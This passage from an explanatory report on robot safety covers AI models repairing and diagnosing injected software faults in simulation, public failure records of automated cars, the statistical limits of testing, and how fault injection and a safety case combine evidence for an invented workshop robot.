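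This happened often. Of 50 tasks with two faults, Opus made successful repairs on 49 but removed both faults in only 17. The count may overstate the problem, since the instructions asked for minimal changes, and 18 of the 32 remaining faults were settings whose correct value the documentation didn't give. But speed limits, timeouts and safety stops do nothing until something else goes wrong, so the team can't tell from ordinary missions whether they work. After any repair, the team should inject the fault that each protection guards against. For the drives' timeout, this means repeating the crash test.

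Dan found that the hidden checks accepted two faulty edits that left the robot turning on the spot at its goal, because the check for standing still measured only forward speed. The invented robot must count as stopped only when both its wheels and its arm are still.

Finding the cause of a failure was harder than repairing the code. Without seeing the code, Opus identified the cause in 32 of 44 tasks with one fault but named both faults in only 10 of 50 tasks with two. Opus had not been told that there could be two. In another experiment, four AI models received the same measurements of each faulty robot and were right in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When they also received the simulator's results for every possible cause, they were right in 89 to 94. A team can therefore keep the measurements from every injected fault, so that an engineer can compare them with the robot's behaviour if it later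 misbehaves at work.

Dan also tested four AI models on 97 real bug fixes from open-source projects, including Navigation2. Opus repaired 88 of the bugs, but the repairs were checked with software tests, not by observing a robot. Like the drone, car and arm experiments, this work was not checked on a physical robot, so the numbers are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how often robots will fail.

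### What fails in deployed robots

Injected faults are informative only if they resemble the faults that occur when robots are in use. Nguyen and colleagues describe the scarcity of data on such faults in household robots as a major obstacle.

Automated cars have a better public record of faults. Nascimento and colleagues collected reports in which Waymo cars failed to detect chains and poles, Cruise cars hit pedestrians who were stationary or partly hidden, and tracking errors led Zoox to recall its vehicles. Tesla drivers have reported that their cars braked for objects that weren't there. These cases confirm that missed and imaginary objects are realistic faults to inject, but the reports don't give the distance driven, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

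The crash reports that US regulators collected from 2021 to 2025 on automated and assisted driving have the same limitation. Of 420 reports that alleged injuries and involved a moving vehicle, 146 described crashes at intersections. This count supports testing at intersections, but it doesn't show which components failed or the risk per crossing.

The best evidence in this area on the software of other robots is Chen and colleagues' study of interaction bugs, but it also lacks operating hours, so a workshop has to collect its own data. Its log should record hours in use, every protective stop and its cause, every component that failed or restarted, and what the robot was carrying. Without the hours, the workshop can't confirm the rates used in the calculations, however carefully it lists failures.

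### Why testing alone can't show that a robot is safe

Suppose a robot runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). A rate is hard to reconcile with a clean record if that probability is below 5%, so the 95% upper limit is the rate at which

e^(−λn) = 0.05, or λ = 3.0/n.

To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the team needs 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand robots would have to run day and night for nearly three and a half years. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, and a software update may restart the count because the earlier hours tested different software.

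If the robot passes all 300 runs of the overload test, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one such run in 100 would fail. This evidence of safety ranges from weak if the network is overloaded every day to strong if that happens once in ten years.

Fault injection shortens the wait because the tester supplies the fault. For each fault, the rate of harm is

rate of the fault × probability that the fault leads to harm.

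Evidence about the components gives the rate of faults, and whole-robot tests put an upper bound on the probability that a fault makes the robot unsafe. Multiplying the two gives an upper estimate of how often faults make the robot unsafe. Shah and colleagues do a similar calculation for memory chips, multiplying the rate of bit flips by the probability that a flip affects the output.

Suppose a voltage dip restarts the invented robot's scanner once in 10,000 hours, and the team wants this fault to cause harm less than once in 10 million hours. At most one dip in 1,000 may then lead to harm, and showing this takes 3,000 runs with an injected dip and no harm. At five minutes per run, the test takes 250 hours, compared with 30 million hours if the team waited for the dips to occur naturally.

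The method works less well for frequent faults. The detector misses someone in the robot's path once every 100 hours, so at most one miss in 100,000 may lead to harm. Showing this takes 300,000 clean runs, or almost three years of continuous testing. For a fault this common, most of the evidence must come from showing that the protective route is independent of the detector, and the tests can only reveal mistakes in that reasoning.

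Testing every combination of faults would also take too long. Twenty components make 190 pairs. If each component can fail in five ways, there are 4,750 pairs of faults, and 300 five-minute runs of each would take more than 13 years. The map is the best guide to which pairs to test. The team should combine faults that share a cause, such as a voltage dip that restarts both the scanner and the main computer. It should also combine each fault with the loss of the protection against it, for example by repeating the missed-person test while the tablet floods the network.

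### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular job and place. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. The table shows four claims for the invented robot.

| Claim | Evidence about components | Evidence from the whole robot | Change that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
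| Stop orders arrive in time | The switch's traffic limit and the calculated delays | Overload test | A new device on the network |
| The protective route rarely fails | A total failure rate of 1.11 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Regular tests of the stop | A different scanner or drive |
| The general route can't disable the protective route | A separate computer, settings and power supply for the safety controller | Crash and missed-person tests on an overloaded network | An update to the main computer |
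| The scanner's zone covers the danger | The scanner's certificate for detecting legs | Missed-person test with every kind of load | A new gripper or a longer part |

A claim needs both component evidence and whole-robot tests. Component evidence can justify a very low failure rate, but only if the team hasn't overlooked any way the components affect each other. Whole-robot tests can reveal overlooked effects but can't justify such a low rate. When the two disagree, the test result overrides the calculation. A network delay of 60 ms in one run of the overload test is enough to show that the calculation behind the 47 ms limit is wrong. The calculation may still be wrong about a rarer case even if all 300 runs stay below 47 ms.

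A fixed set of tests also becomes less useful as developers learn to pass it. Guidance in the University of York's *2.1 System-level verification* proposes a program that searches for human movements that are close to normal, safe ones but would cause a collision. The smaller the change from a safe movement to a fatal one, the worse the robot's rating. On the invented robot, testers could start with a dummy that walks past safely and bend its path a little more each time until the robot touches it.

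The guidance recommends repeating the assessment at least after every major update, with sessions expected to last 15 to 30 minutes. The method is meant to produce a rating that consumers can compare, not a safety case, and its developers say it is still at a very early stage.

The team also needs to check the argument once the robot is at work, because its numbers are predictions. If the log shows that voltage dips restart the scanner once a month instead of once in 10,000 hours, the upper limit on harm from that fault rises about fourteenfold, to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The claim about the protective route no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt, and the team has to repair the power supply or slow the robot down before the robot continues working.
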